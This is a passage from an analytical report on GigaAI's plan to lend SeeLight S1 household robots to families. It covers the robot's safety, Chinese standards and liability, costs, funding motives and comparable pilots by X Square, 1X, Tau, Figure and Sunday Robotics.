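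PIPL requires companies to secure personal data, for example by encrypting it, but it doesn't set safety standards for motors. A physical switch that cuts power to the arms regardless of what the software is doing would help protect people from both hackers and ordinary faults. GigaAI hasn't said whether the S1 has one.

### Does it stop before it touches a child?

News reports give two versions of GigaAI's main safety claim. On 21 May, the day after the launch, ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1* (2026) reported that the robot stops immediately if it accidentally touches a person or pet. News Times' *Meet China’s new humanoid robot*, which credits the South China Morning Post, reports that the robot stops when children or animals "come too close".

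GigaAI more likely meant the first version. ProPakistani and eWeek both call the feature a compliant control mechanism, and in robotics, compliance usually means an arm gives way when something pushes against it. Nobody has published a test of either version.

The difference matters because a moving robot can't stop instantly. If it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows down at rate *a*, its stopping distance is:

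*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the S1 rolled at half a metre per second, reacted in 0.2 seconds and slowed by one metre per second each second, it would need about 23 centimetres to stop. It could push a toddler that far if it began braking only on contact. If it began braking 50 centimetres away, it would stop before reaching a toddler who was standing still, but one running towards it at a metre per second would reach it before it had stopped.

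Good sensing all round the body would help, but many robots lack it. Chen Yihao, who heads a robot training centre at a Tsinghua-linked institute in Zhejiang, told 房 and colleagues that large humanoids following preset paths can't sense people or pets approaching from behind or the side. His centre is developing a pressure-sensitive skin that stops the robot on contact and ultrasonic sensors that slow it down earlier, which in effect covers both versions of GigaAI's claim.

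Stiff arms are another danger. Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, told the same reporters that most humanoids drive their arms firmly towards a set position. If the position estimated from the cameras is off by a few centimetres, the arm can hit something else with the force of tens of kilograms. A former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that a malfunctioning Figure 02 robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel fridge door. Compliant control should make such blows much weaker, if it works as GigaAI says.

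### Wheels, and the hazards that remain

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its feet to stay upright, so it may collapse if its power fails or someone presses an emergency stop. A wheeled robot can stay upright without moving, as long as its centre of mass stays above its base. It also can't kick anyone. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, June 2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest.

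But a wheeled robot can still tip over if it hits a door sill or someone leans on it, and it could fall on an unsteady person who grabs it for support. The June reports don't give the S1's weight, so suppose it weighs 80 kilograms, with its centre of mass above the middle of a base 60 centimetres wide. An old man stumbles and grabs a gripper stretched out 70 centimetres from the middle of the base, or 40 centimetres beyond its edge. The robot starts to tip when the weight he puts on the gripper times 40 equals the robot's weight times 30, so 60 kilograms is enough. If the base were 26% narrower, as the SeeLight S2's might be, about 37 kilograms would be enough.

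Stopping on contact doesn't remove every hazard:

| Hazard | Example | Would stopping be enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot food | A child reaches for a bowl of soup in the gripper | No, the soup can still spill | Lids, and no hot liquids near children |
| Knives | A toddler reaches up while the robot chops | Only if it stops before contact | A ban on knives during the trial |
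| Pinching | The gripper closes on a finger | No, it must also let go | Force limits and automatic release |
| Tipping | An unsteady person leans on the arm | No | A wide, heavy base |
| Tripping | The robot stands in a dark hallway | No, it is already still | A light and a fixed parking place |

The first of these is already relevant, since the S1 served microwaved chicken in the June demonstration that Shen and Du reported. The launch footage also showed it chopping vegetables, but GigaAI could leave knives out of the family trial without losing much. Ye Yun told 房 and colleagues that robots would need long testing in real settings before ordinary families could safely have them, which is an argument for starting with cold food and adult-only homes.

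### What the standards require

The main international standard is ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile "servant" robots that fetch and carry things. Under the standard, the maker lists the robot's hazards, judges how serious each is, and changes the design to remove as many as possible. The maker then adds safeguards for the rest, such as a protective stop, and warns users about any remaining danger. The standard covers tipping, collisions, trapped fingers and wrong decisions by the robot.

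That last item is hard to test in the S1. A tester can push the robot and measure when it tips, but can't test its software in every kitchen where it might mistake a hot pan for a cold one.

China adopted the standard in 2018 as GB/T 36530. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company can generally ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding. GigaAI hasn't said that the S1 meets it. Families could ask for a test certificate under this standard, which would be better evidence of safety than a promise that the robot stops for pets.

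Newer Chinese standards are coming quickly, but few would help a family that received a robot today:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 36530 | In force, voluntary | Sets safety requirements for personal care robots |
| Six national humanoid standards | Approved by October, voluntary | One covers how robots perceive their surroundings |
| Identification codes for robots | Draft from November | Would make each robot traceable |
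| Nine mandatory humanoid standards | Proposed, comments due by 9 December | Would cover ethics, electrical and mechanical safety, among others |

Gasgoo reported the six approved standards in *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), and National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported the draft rules on identification codes. The industry ministry wants at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), so the gaps may close within a few years.

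The nine mandatory standards matter most, because a maker couldn't opt out of them, but the ministry is still only asking for comments on its plan to write them. According to Xinhua's Chinese report of 2 December, the ethics standard would require robots to protect private scenes automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete recordings on time. Robots would also need users' confirmation before intimate physical contact, and the data would have to be irreversibly destroyed when a robot is scrapped. Several of these rules would address the problems that the Roomba leak exposed, but they will probably come too late for a family trial in the coming months.

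### Who pays if something goes wrong?

The company must make the robot safe even though it is free. The State Council's consumer protection regulations, in force since July 2024, expressly require goods that a business provides free for trial use to be safe for people and their property.

The Civil Code also makes a producer liable for harm from a defective product, whether or not the producer was careless. If an S1's gripper failed and dropped hot soup on a child, the parents would have to prove that the gripper was defective and that the defect injured the child.

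The firm might have a defence because the robot was on loan. China's Product Quality Law applies to products made for sale, and a producer isn't liable under it if it proves that it never put the product into circulation. The firm could argue that a test robot hasn't reached the market, though that would be difficult if it had delivered the robot to 100 households and was promoting it as a consumer product. If a court accepted the argument, the family would probably have to prove negligence, which is much harder when the firm holds the robot's records.

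A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. Under the law, a product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails to meet compulsory safety standards, and there are no compulsory standards for humanoids yet. A robot that burns a child because its gripper fails is fairly clearly defective, but it is less clear whether a robot is defective if it breaks a bowl because it sometimes misjudges distances, as the company warned the family it would.

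The contract could decide who bears small losses, but it couldn't remove liability for injuries. Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any clause that excludes liability for physically injuring the other party, or for damaging their property deliberately or through gross negligence. A family might therefore sign away its claim for a bowl broken through ordinary carelessness, but not for a burn. The family's own carelessness could reduce its compensation, for example if someone told the robot to carry boiling soup past a crawling baby.

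A company cannot blame the robot either. Zhang told Legal Daily that "autonomous behaviour" by a machine must not dilute the responsibility of the people and firms behind it. 段 and colleagues think it is unsettled who should pay when a robot's own decisions cause harm. These views are compatible, because some firm may clearly have to pay even if it is unclear whether that is GigaAI, the Wuhan firm or a parts supplier. An injured family would do well to claim against both GigaAI and the Wuhan firm.

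The robot's recordings would be important evidence after an accident. PIPL gives people a right to copy their personal information, which could help a family obtain video in which they appear. It wouldn't clearly give them a right to the motor readings or the software version, so the contract should promise those too.

Neither company has announced insurance for the trial, although Chinese insurers have offered policies for humanoid robots since 2025. If the Wuhan firm had few assets and no insurance, a family could win in court and still struggle to collect damages. Before accepting a robot, a family should ask who the insurer is, how much the policy would pay at most, and whether it covers visitors as well as residents.

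## Why lend the robots for free?

The simplest explanation is that GigaAI can't yet sell the SeeLight S1 to ordinary families. The robot costs too much and does too few chores, and the company needs lived-in homes to improve it. The trial also gives GigaAI something to show investors and officials, but the company had raised most of this year's money before launching the robot.

### The price problem

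Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, told Wu in June that humanoids were still too expensive for ordinary families, but he didn't give a figure. GigaAI wants to bring the price below 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) by mid-2027. Its survey found that people considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan acceptable, so a price just under the target would be near the top of that range. People also tend to overstate in surveys how much they would pay.

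Industry prices are falling fast enough to make the target plausible. The average price of Unitree's humanoids dropped from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The first drop was 56%. A similar drop would bring the S1 below 100,000 yuan within a year only if its price started below about 228,000 yuan.

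The comparison with Unitree may be too optimistic, because an average price also falls when a company sells more of its small, cheap models. Leju Robotics cut the average price of its Kuavo series by only 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan. At that rate, the Kuavo would take nearly four more years to reach 100,000 yuan. But Astribot already sells an industrial humanoid from 89,900 yuan. GigaAI can probably build a robot at its target price, but it is less clear that the robot would be good at housework.

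Shang's team hopes to cut costs through mass production and Chinese-made parts. Developing the robot and setting up a production line cost about the same however many robots the company makes. If these fixed costs came to 50 million yuan, for example, they would add 500,000 yuan to the cost of each robot if the company made 100, but 5,000 yuan if it made 10,000. GigaAI therefore needs many buyers to make the robot cheap, but it won't attract them while the robot is expensive. Lending out 100 robots won't solve this problem, but it could expose design faults before the company pays for a large production line.

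### Would it pay for itself?

A family could compare the robot with part-time domestic help. If the robot costs *P* yuan, saves *h* hours of housework a week and needs *m* yuan of maintenance a year, and a helper charges *w* yuan an hour, the payback time in years is:

*P* / (52*hw* − *m*)

The table assumes that a helper charges 40 yuan an hour, which is an illustrative rate, and that maintenance is free:

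| Housework saved per week | Yearly cost of a helper for those hours | Payback at 50,000 yuan | Payback at 100,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 7,280 yuan | 6.9 years | 13.7 years |
| 7 hours | 14,560 yuan | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 14 hours | 29,120 yuan | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

If helpers charged 30 yuan, a robot would take a third longer to pay for itself. Maintenance could add even more time. At 5,000 yuan a year, it would lengthen the payback period of a 100,000-yuan robot that saves seven hours a week from 6.9 years to 10.5.

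Fourteen hours would be most of a couple's housework. In the National Bureau of Statistics' 2018 time-use survey, men averaged 45 minutes of housework a day and women two hours and six minutes, or about 20 hours a week for a couple. The skills GigaAI has named for the S1 cover only part of that work.

The time a robot saves also differs from the time it spends working. Suppose that making a simple hot breakfast takes a person five minutes, that the robot succeeds 85% of the time, as the Maker H01 did at preparing and heating food, and that each failure adds ten minutes of work for someone. The average saving is 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10, or 2.75 minutes per breakfast. That is about 17 hours a year, worth less than 700 yuan at the helper's rate. Such a robot would have to do many more chores, or fail much less often, to be worth even 50,000 yuan as a labour-saving device.

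Some families would value a robot more highly. For an elderly couple, being able to stay in their own home because of a robot would be worth far more than a helper's wages, and other people don't want a stranger in the house. But a helper can also scrub the bathroom and notice that someone is ill, and the family can stop paying the helper at any time.

### The need for help at home

GigaAI is right that many households need help. China had 310 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2024, 22% of its population, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. When both adults in a family work, they have to fit housework into evenings and weekends, and the time-use survey suggests that women do nearly three-quarters of it.

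These figures show a need, but not necessarily a market for the S1. Many of those 310 million people are healthy and do their own housework. The frailest need help with washing, dressing and getting out of bed, and GigaAI doesn't claim the S1 can do any of these.

Shang's optimistic forecast is that household robots will reach ordinary families in three to five years. Huang Quanzhou of the innovation centre expects them to reach wealthy estates and care homes first, and ordinary homes after five years or more. Huang's order makes economic sense because rich families don't have to worry about recouping the price, and a care home can share one robot among many residents and have staff on hand when it gets stuck. Both forecasts put widespread use well after mid-2027, so neither man seems to think a lower price will be enough.

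### What investors get from the trial

GigaAI raised 1 billion yuan in March, 1.5 billion in April and another 1 billion in June, according to *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地* in the Securities Times (证券时报). Zhidongxi reported in July that the April round valued the company at more than 10 billion yuan. GigaAI said it would spend the June money on data, algorithms and AI models, and on getting its robots into homes and factories.

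A home trial helps a company raise money because anyone can understand 100 robots in people's homes, while few investors can judge a world model from a research paper. Near the top, Zhidongxi's June article cites the 100-unit home order as proof that the technology is reaching customers. Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026) repeated the claim in English the same day. The announcement came eight days after Wu's report on the free places for families, so the two stories reinforced each other.

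But the trial can't explain most of the fundraising. GigaAI had raised 2.5 billion of the 3.5 billion yuan before it unveiled the S1 on 20 May. The June investors had probably also decided before the press reported the free places, since funding rounds usually take weeks or months to negotiate. GigaAI may have told investors about its plans in private, but those investors were backing a company that also sells driving simulators and factory robots.

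The publicity would have been more useful for the next funding round. In July, Huang Guan told Bloomberg that GigaAI was close to completing one at a $3 billion valuation, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *世界模型开发商极佳视界最快今年上市，IPO前估值30亿美元* (2026). That is about 20 billion yuan, roughly double the April threshold.

The cost of the trial doesn't indicate the motive either. If each robot cost as much as Leju's average Kuavo, all 100 would cost about 31 million yuan, less than 1% of what GigaAI raised between March and June. That would be cheap whether the trial is an advertising campaign or a research project.

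GigaAI got press coverage for the plan in June and has apparently not delivered a robot to any family since. That is a fair reason to suspect a publicity stunt, but a delay is just as likely in a genuine trial of an unfinished robot. If the company wanted only publicity, a few photogenic families would be enough, and much easier to look after than 100. GigaAI would have the same practical reasons to run the trial even if it had no investors to impress.

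### Is GigaAI going public?

GigaAI plans to list in Hong Kong but has made inconsistent statements about the listing. Bloomberg reported in July that the company was discussing a listing as early as 2026. Huang said GigaAI would be the first world-model start-up anywhere to go public, but declined to say whether he had approached any banks. The next day, GigaAI told STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) that the reports of a 2026 listing were based on a misreading of its founder's interview and were not official information.

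Eight weeks later, on 16 September, Ke reported that GigaAI had become a joint-stock company and planned to apply to list on the Hong Kong exchange. Becoming a joint-stock company is a normal step before a listing, so the July denial may have been about the date or about who was entitled to announce the plan. Ke didn't say when GigaAI would apply or whether the $3 billion round had closed. There seem to be no later reports of a filing, but GigaAI could have filed already, because Hong Kong lets some technology companies apply confidentially.

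A stock market listing would give the company more reason to take its promises about the trial seriously. A company can describe an order in a press release without naming the buyer, but a misleading claim about that order in a prospectus could expose the company and its directors to legal action.

### What the government wants

The Hubei government wants a local humanoid industry and aims to source 85% of core robot parts within the province. Its 10-billion-yuan fund invests mainly through other funds. Optics Valley already has more than 30 companies in the supply chain, according to Wu. A robot that becomes well known for helping Wuhan families would be good publicity for all of these companies.

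The clearest provincial support for the S1 is help from the government-created innovation centre. The investors named in reports on GigaAI's funding rounds include state-backed funds, but not Hubei's. Provincial money could still have reached GigaAI through another fund, or gone into the Wuhan firm, whose shareholders are unknown.

The local-parts goal could make it harder to build a cheaper robot. Shang wants to save money by using parts made in China, which could come from Shenzhen or Suzhou. If GigaAI had to buy most of them in Hubei, it would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

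National policy is a weaker explanation for the trial. On 3 June, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a campaign to put 10,000 robots to work by the end of the year, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) dates the directive to 9 June, possibly its publication date. Ten provinces must each find at least 20 uses for the robots, and each central state-owned company must find at least 10. The target industries include manufacturing, logistics, retail, healthcare and emergency response. Neither article lists private homes among the campaign's targets, and even if the 100 family robots counted, they would make up only 1% of the total.

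GigaAI had also announced in May, before the campaign began, that it planned free home trials. The campaign might explain why the company then brought the family trial forward, but the only evidence for this is that the new date appeared in the same week that Beijing set its year-end target.

The campaign helps explain why the robots are free. According to Trivium, robots need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to be the test case. Beijing can tell state-owned companies to go first, but it can't easily order families to, so GigaAI has to make the offer attractive enough for them to volunteer.

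### Why not start in factories?

Many in the industry would start outside the home. Factories are more predictable than homes and can get much more work out of each robot. Allowing for charging, a robot with the S1's battery could in principle work about 19 hours a day, while a family might have an hour or two of suitable chores. A factory could therefore justify paying a higher price for the robot than a household could. Much the same argument could apply to hotels and serviced apartments, where Huang Qingqiu of 墨奇智能 would start.

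GigaAI's plans are partly consistent with the sceptics' view. In June, it announced that it would deploy 1,000 Maker robots in Wuxi over three years with the manufacturer Longsheng Technology (隆盛科技), ten times the number of free places for families. So GigaAI isn't relying on homes to prove that its robots can earn money, and it can treat the family trial as an investment in a later market and in the varied data that factories can't provide.

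The agreement with the furniture chain Red Star Macalline, which GigaAI publicised in August, points to a third route. The promotional text on Jinri Redian describes a "cooperation consensus" to test robots in the chain's malls, where they would greet customers, show them around and patrol the floors. The companies will also explore opening shops where people can try the robots. The text gives no number of robots or malls, no opening date and no financial terms, so the companies may have agreed to little more than further talks.

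The agreement is modest evidence that GigaAI does want to sell its robots to families, and isn't only using the robots to collect data or attract investors. A robot would learn little about folding laundry from greeting shoppers, but furniture malls are a sensible place to sell a household robot because they attract people already spending money on their homes.

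## How does it compare with other home-robot pilots?

GigaAI's plan to lend robots to strangers for free is unusual. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, sends a robot and a human cleaner to paying customers for three hours at a time. The Norwegian-American company 1X is selling a two-legged robot called NEO, with remote operators to help it. Figure, in California, has tested its humanoid in 30 houses it rented for the purpose. X Square has the most experience with ordinary households, having reached about 200 by June 2026, and Figure has published the most informative results. But none of these companies has shown that a robot can stay in a family's home for months and be worth having.

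### A cleaner, a robot and an engineer

X Square started its service in Shenzhen in March with 58.com, a platform where people book household help. The company announced it as China's first home-cleaning robot service (X Square Robot, 2026). A human cleaner scrubs the floors and wipes the windows while a wheeled robot with two arms tidies up. By June the service had expanded to Beijing.

The price of a robot cleaning visit seems to have doubled since the launch. Shenzhen Daily's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) quotes a resident who had found a three-hour visit for 74 yuan, about half the price of an ordinary clean. In June, AFP's *AI Robot Cleaners Leave the Lab for China's Living Rooms* gave the price as 149 yuan ($22). The March price of 74 yuan was almost exactly half that, so it was probably an introductory discount.

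梁 (2026) points out in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* that even the full price is only what a human cleaner costs. Customers get the robot as an extra, so their bookings are poor evidence of what anyone would pay for the robot alone. X Square is almost certainly losing money, because the fee works out at about 50 yuan an hour and has to cover the cleaner, an engineer and transport for the robot.

Reports of the visits vary a lot. Shenzhen Daily reported that at the home of a customer called Chen Guo, the robot sorted shoes, picked up toys and returned books from a sofa to the bookcase. It also cleaned the cat's litter box and held one side of a duvet while the cleaner folded the other. The article gives no timings, and its photograph came from Chen.

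AFP describes a visit to a flat in Beijing that went more slowly. The robot picked up rubbish and folded clothes while the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees. It took several minutes to fold one pair of trousers. Lin said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". The customer, Tan Pei, had booked out of curiosity and thought the trousers turned out quite well.

People quoted in 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) were more critical, having watched the robot spend minutes working out a simple movement at a desk and fail to find the shoe cabinet. The article estimates that a job a cleaner finishes in one minute could take the robot half an hour. At that rate, the robot would do six minutes' worth of a cleaner's work in a three-hour visit. The robot may do better on a good day, but the estimate is consistent with Lin's faint praise.

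In August, National Business Daily asked Gan Ruyi, the partner in charge of X Square's algorithms, about customers' complaints over speed and noise (*机器人进家庭：速度慢、噪音大！*, 2026). Gan accepted that the technology needed to improve and added that real users don't live according to a script.

### How much of the work does the robot do alone?

X Square's statements about human help are inconsistent. Its April press release, *Real Home Robot Maids Are Here* (2026), calls the robots autonomous. But later that month, the chief executive, Wang Qian, told 赵 (2026), in *对话自变量CEO王潜*, that when the robot can't manage something, it signals to a remote operator, who takes over and then hands control back to the AI. Wang compared this to the way Baidu runs its driverless taxis.

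Wang also said that the company hardly needed its own staff on site any more. Two months later, in June, 梁 reported that an engineer still came along with the cleaner and the robot, and AFP met one, Hu Bowen, who had helped the robot into the flat. Wang may have been describing the service X Square hoped to run soon.

The company has not published how often operators take over, so a customer who watches the robot fold trousers can't tell how much of the work the software did. The same doubt applies to the SeeLight S1, but X Square has at least explained that it uses remote operators and what they are for.

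X Square's privacy promises are also more specific than GigaAI's. The robot stays off unless the customer agrees, according to Liang, and X Square masks the images and doesn't share the data with third parties. Gan told National Business Daily that the masking happens on the robot. These are the company's own assurances, and they don't specify what a remote operator sees. An operator steering the arms needs a clear view of objects such as a cup or table, but not of anyone's face.

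An X Square customer who refuses consent loses very little, because the cleaner can do the job without the robot. A family that refuses in GigaAI's trial would have to give up the robot, which is the reason for taking part. So an X Square customer can choose more freely, even if the two companies' consent forms turn out to be similar.

AFP says such services are largely a data-gathering exercise for the companies and a novelty for the customers. Gan insists that X Square's service meets real needs. It can do that and gather data too, and Hu told AFP that data from completely unfamiliar homes was very helpful for the robot's growth. But 200 three-hour visits produce at most 600 hours of data, which 100 robots working an hour a day would produce in six days. X Square gets more variety, since each new booking can show the robot a different home.

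### Did X Square's robots move in?

On 21 April, X Square said robots with a new AI model, WALL-B, would enter real homes in 35 days, which would have been 26 May. The company had reportedly trained the model on data from more than 100 households. National Business Daily suggested in a headline at the time that robot "interns" would live with families.

In the interview with Zhao, Wang described a more modest plan, in which the robots would work through a paid service on 58.com's platform that anyone could order. Wang set no target for the number of homes. The robots that reporters described in June visited for three hours, and there seems to be no report of one staying with a family. The April announcement was probably about an upgrade to the existing service.

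Wang also said that from May the robot should, in theory, be able to do everything asked of it within its physical reach. The robot that couldn't find the shoe cabinet fell well short of that. However, it isn't clear whether the robots in the June reports were already using WALL-B, so the new model may not be the cause.

X Square's progress since the summer is hard to measure because the latest available figure, about 200 households, dates from June. 李良韦 (2026) asks in *自变量机器人入局家务，家用具身智能迎来破晓时刻？*, a DoNews column of 3 November, whether the company's push into homes is a real breakthrough or another illusion created by investors' enthusiasm.

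The service undermines GigaAI's "China's first" claim, since X Square's similar robot was tidying Chen's home two months before GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1. GigaAI could still become the first company to leave a robot with a family.

geekspin makes the two projects sound connected by writing that the Wuhan initiative "builds on" the Shenzhen pilot. They belong to separate companies, and neither has announced any cooperation on home trials.

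### Whose robot took ten minutes to fold a garment?

The best-known complaints about robot housekeepers appeared in the Global Times article on the SeeLight S1, but they probably concern X Square's robot. Shen and Du wrote that robots could spend ten minutes on one garment and more than five minutes tidying four books, and that they spilled water. They attributed these complaints to media reports without identifying the reports or the robots.

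eWeek then applied the complaints to the S1. Its article lists them as limitations of GigaAI's robots and says users had reported that "the robot" could spill water. A reader would assume that families in Wuhan had been complaining about the S1.

The complaints are very unlikely to be about the S1s. They were in print by 7 June, and the first S1s had reportedly been in workers' housing only since 31 May. No published report quotes a tenant. X Square had been selling a housekeeping service since March, and the slow desk tidying that 金角财经 describes closely resembles the complaint about the books. The several minutes AFP reported for folding a pair of trousers is somewhat faster than ten minutes for a garment, but some clothes are harder to fold.

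The original report has not been found, so the match with X Square is an inference. It may have come from the Chinese magazine Vista, which Shen and Du cite for a researcher's comments just before they mention the complaints. If Vista interviewed the users, its article may name the robot.

None of this means the S1 is faster. Nobody has published how long the robot takes to fold a shirt in a home, and GigaAI could easily receive the same complaints once families have used it.

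However, slowness would matter less in GigaAI's trial than it does in X Square's service. A robot that takes ten minutes per garment can fold 18 in three hours. That is a poor result for a customer who has set aside an afternoon for cleaning, but a family that leaves the robot with the laundry before work might not care whether it finishes at ten or at noon. Spilled water would be a bigger problem for that family, because nobody would be home to wipe it up.

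### NEO and its remote operators

1X's NEO is a consumer product rather than a trial. It is a soft-covered humanoid on two legs. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists the maker's figures for its height (1.68 metres), weight (30 kilograms) and battery life (about four hours). NEO is almost exactly as tall as the S1 but runs for half as long.

Customers pay a $200 deposit and then either buy NEO for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month, Mielnik reported in July 2026 in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. The rent adds up to the purchase price after 40 months. At $20,000, or roughly 135,000 yuan, NEO costs about a third more than the 100,000 yuan GigaAI hopes to get below by mid-2027.

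It is unclear whether 1X has delivered a NEO to any customer. Mielnik expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of 2026. On 9 October, Mchunu still described it as available for pre-order, but Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, a buying guide updated in late October, says it is already shipping. The Russian magazine Computerra reported on 25 October that NEO is on sale (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* [Humanoids have finally come to people's flats, but with one awkward catch], 2026), but this doesn't prove that 1X has delivered any. There appears to be no published count of deliveries, and no review by an owner who has lived with the robot.

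A person in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Mielnik also reports that NEO won't be fully autonomous at first and that the use of human operators has raised doubts about privacy. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that owners would decide when an operator could connect, and that they could put parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. These limits would help, but blurring a person doesn't hide a letter on the table or the contents of a medicine cabinet.

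Joanna Stern, who tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal that month, didn't see it do any chores without an operator. Even with an operator, NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, so poor AI isn't the only reason home robots are slow.

NEO's hardware has probably improved since then. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) described new water-resistant hands that can sense touch and control their force. They should hold a glass better than simple grippers. But Vargas thinks the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

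1X also needs autonomy for financial reasons. If an operator cost $15 an hour, a customer's $499 monthly fee would pay for 33 hours, or just over an hour a day. That would leave nothing for the robot, its repairs or the company's profit. Remote control can help 1X start a rental business, but at this price operators can't do most of the housework for long.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up with fewer than ten employees, relies even more on operators. 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026) reported in August that Tau's humanoids clean homes for about 200 yuan ($30) an hour, entirely by remote control. Tau plans to enter homes with operator-controlled robots first, then train its AI on data from those visits.

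Tau's promotional videos show a robot mopping a floor, picking up litter on the way and washing its own hands. The videos run at normal speed, while most companies play footage of robots doing housework at double speed or faster, according to 量子位. If the videos are representative, a robot can do these chores at a reasonable pace when a person makes the decisions. Tau has not said how many homes it has cleaned, and the article doesn't quote any customers.

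### Figure's 30 rented houses

Figure has tested its robot in more unfamiliar homes than GigaAI has, but not with families. Figure's chief executive announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work in them without new training (Adcock, 2026). Nobody depended on the robot for housework.

The robot, Figure 03, had three tasks: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The trials took place in 30 unfamiliar homes, an average of 14 per home.

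腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial of Figure's robot counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without anyone stepping in for safety. To tidy the living room, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A towel had to be completely folded and in the basket, and the pillows and quilt had to be in place at the top of the bed.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which usually means that an AI model does something it hasn't been trained to do. Here it means that the homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. The result can't be compared directly with the 13% that GigaAI reported for a Maker H01 in unfamiliar conditions, because GigaAI did no task-specific training and tested different chores.

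Figure also tested a model that had the same task training but hadn't first learned from Index, the company's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model succeeded only 9% of the time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports both success rates, which are good evidence that the recordings helped.

But 9% is a weak baseline. The weaker model started from random settings, according to 腾讯科技, while Figure's previous model, Helix 02, was built on an existing AI model that could already process images and language. A competitor without Index would probably also start from a model like that, and might do better than 9%. 爱范儿 mentions a more demanding comparison, in which the new model, Helix 2.5, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

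A 56% success rate is still too low for a household. If a family wanted all three chores done each morning, the robot would complete them all on at most 18% of mornings, assuming that Figure tested each chore equally often and that success at one doesn't affect the others.

Adcock also posted what he described as four hours of footage from the homes. That would average 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, too short for a robot to pick up 13 toys, so the footage probably leaves out many of the trials. It would be useful to know whether Figure chose which ones to include.

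Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told 人民日报海外版 that the result still needed independent verification and was clearly not reliable enough for commercial use, but he saw it as a sign of progress in handling new settings. That seems fair, because the test had clear rules and a published failure rate. GigaAI has provided neither for the S1 in anyone's home.

### Does a company need robots in homes to get the data?

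Figure gathers much of its training data from people, so it can collect that data before its robots are ready for families. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with the property firm Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. It also reported that a robot had learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only first-person videos of people.

Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* describes Figure's deal with Brookfield as giving it access to video from 100,000 homes. But 100,000 is the number of homes Brookfield owns, according to Figure's announcement, and Figure may be filming in only a fraction of them.

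Even so, Figure's collection is growing very quickly. The company says that Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to 腾讯科技. At that rate, about 50,000 hours a day, Figure would take 20 days to collect the one million hours that GigaAI is targeting. An hour of these recordings is less useful than an hour of real-robot data, but Figure can collect about 500 times as many hours as GigaAI would get from 100 S1s each working an hour a day.

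This weakens the argument that a company has to put unfinished robots into homes to get enough data. Figure will still need a home trial to find out whether families want to keep its robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (6 December 2026) says Adcock is promising robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen, and is facing new scrutiny over his claims.

### Sunday Robotics

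Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, is planning what may be the pilot most like GigaAI's. In November 2025 it invited households to apply for 50 places in a test of its wheeled robot, Memo, with deliveries from late 2026. Like GigaAI, it wants to place an unfinished robot with selected families.

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no report of a family receiving a Memo. Sunday still has a few weeks to meet its date, but the third quarter, GigaAI's target, ended in September. If both trials go ahead, they will be easier to compare with each other than with X Square's visits or Figure's test.

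### Supervision, demand and the record so far

GigaAI's trial would be riskier than X Square's service because the robot would stay after the engineer had left. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that home robots currently need supervision by people who can trigger an emergency stop. X Square has a cleaner in the flat throughout the visit, and usually an engineer as well. A family with an S1 would have to supervise it themselves, or let it run unsupervised while they slept or were at work. GigaAI could begin with short supervised sessions, but the trial would then be much more like X Square's service than the loan GigaAI announced.

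The pilots also produce different evidence of demand. GigaAI's 2,000 messages cost the senders nothing. A NEO deposit is a stronger sign of interest, but it is only 1% of the purchase price. An X Square booking is paid in full, though mostly for the cleaner. The best evidence would be data showing that customers pay for a robot and keep it after the novelty has worn off, but no company has published this.

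The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Not published" means that no figure or statement appears to be public.

| Pilot | Who gets the robot, and who pays | For how long | Human help | Data | Homes reached | What users report |
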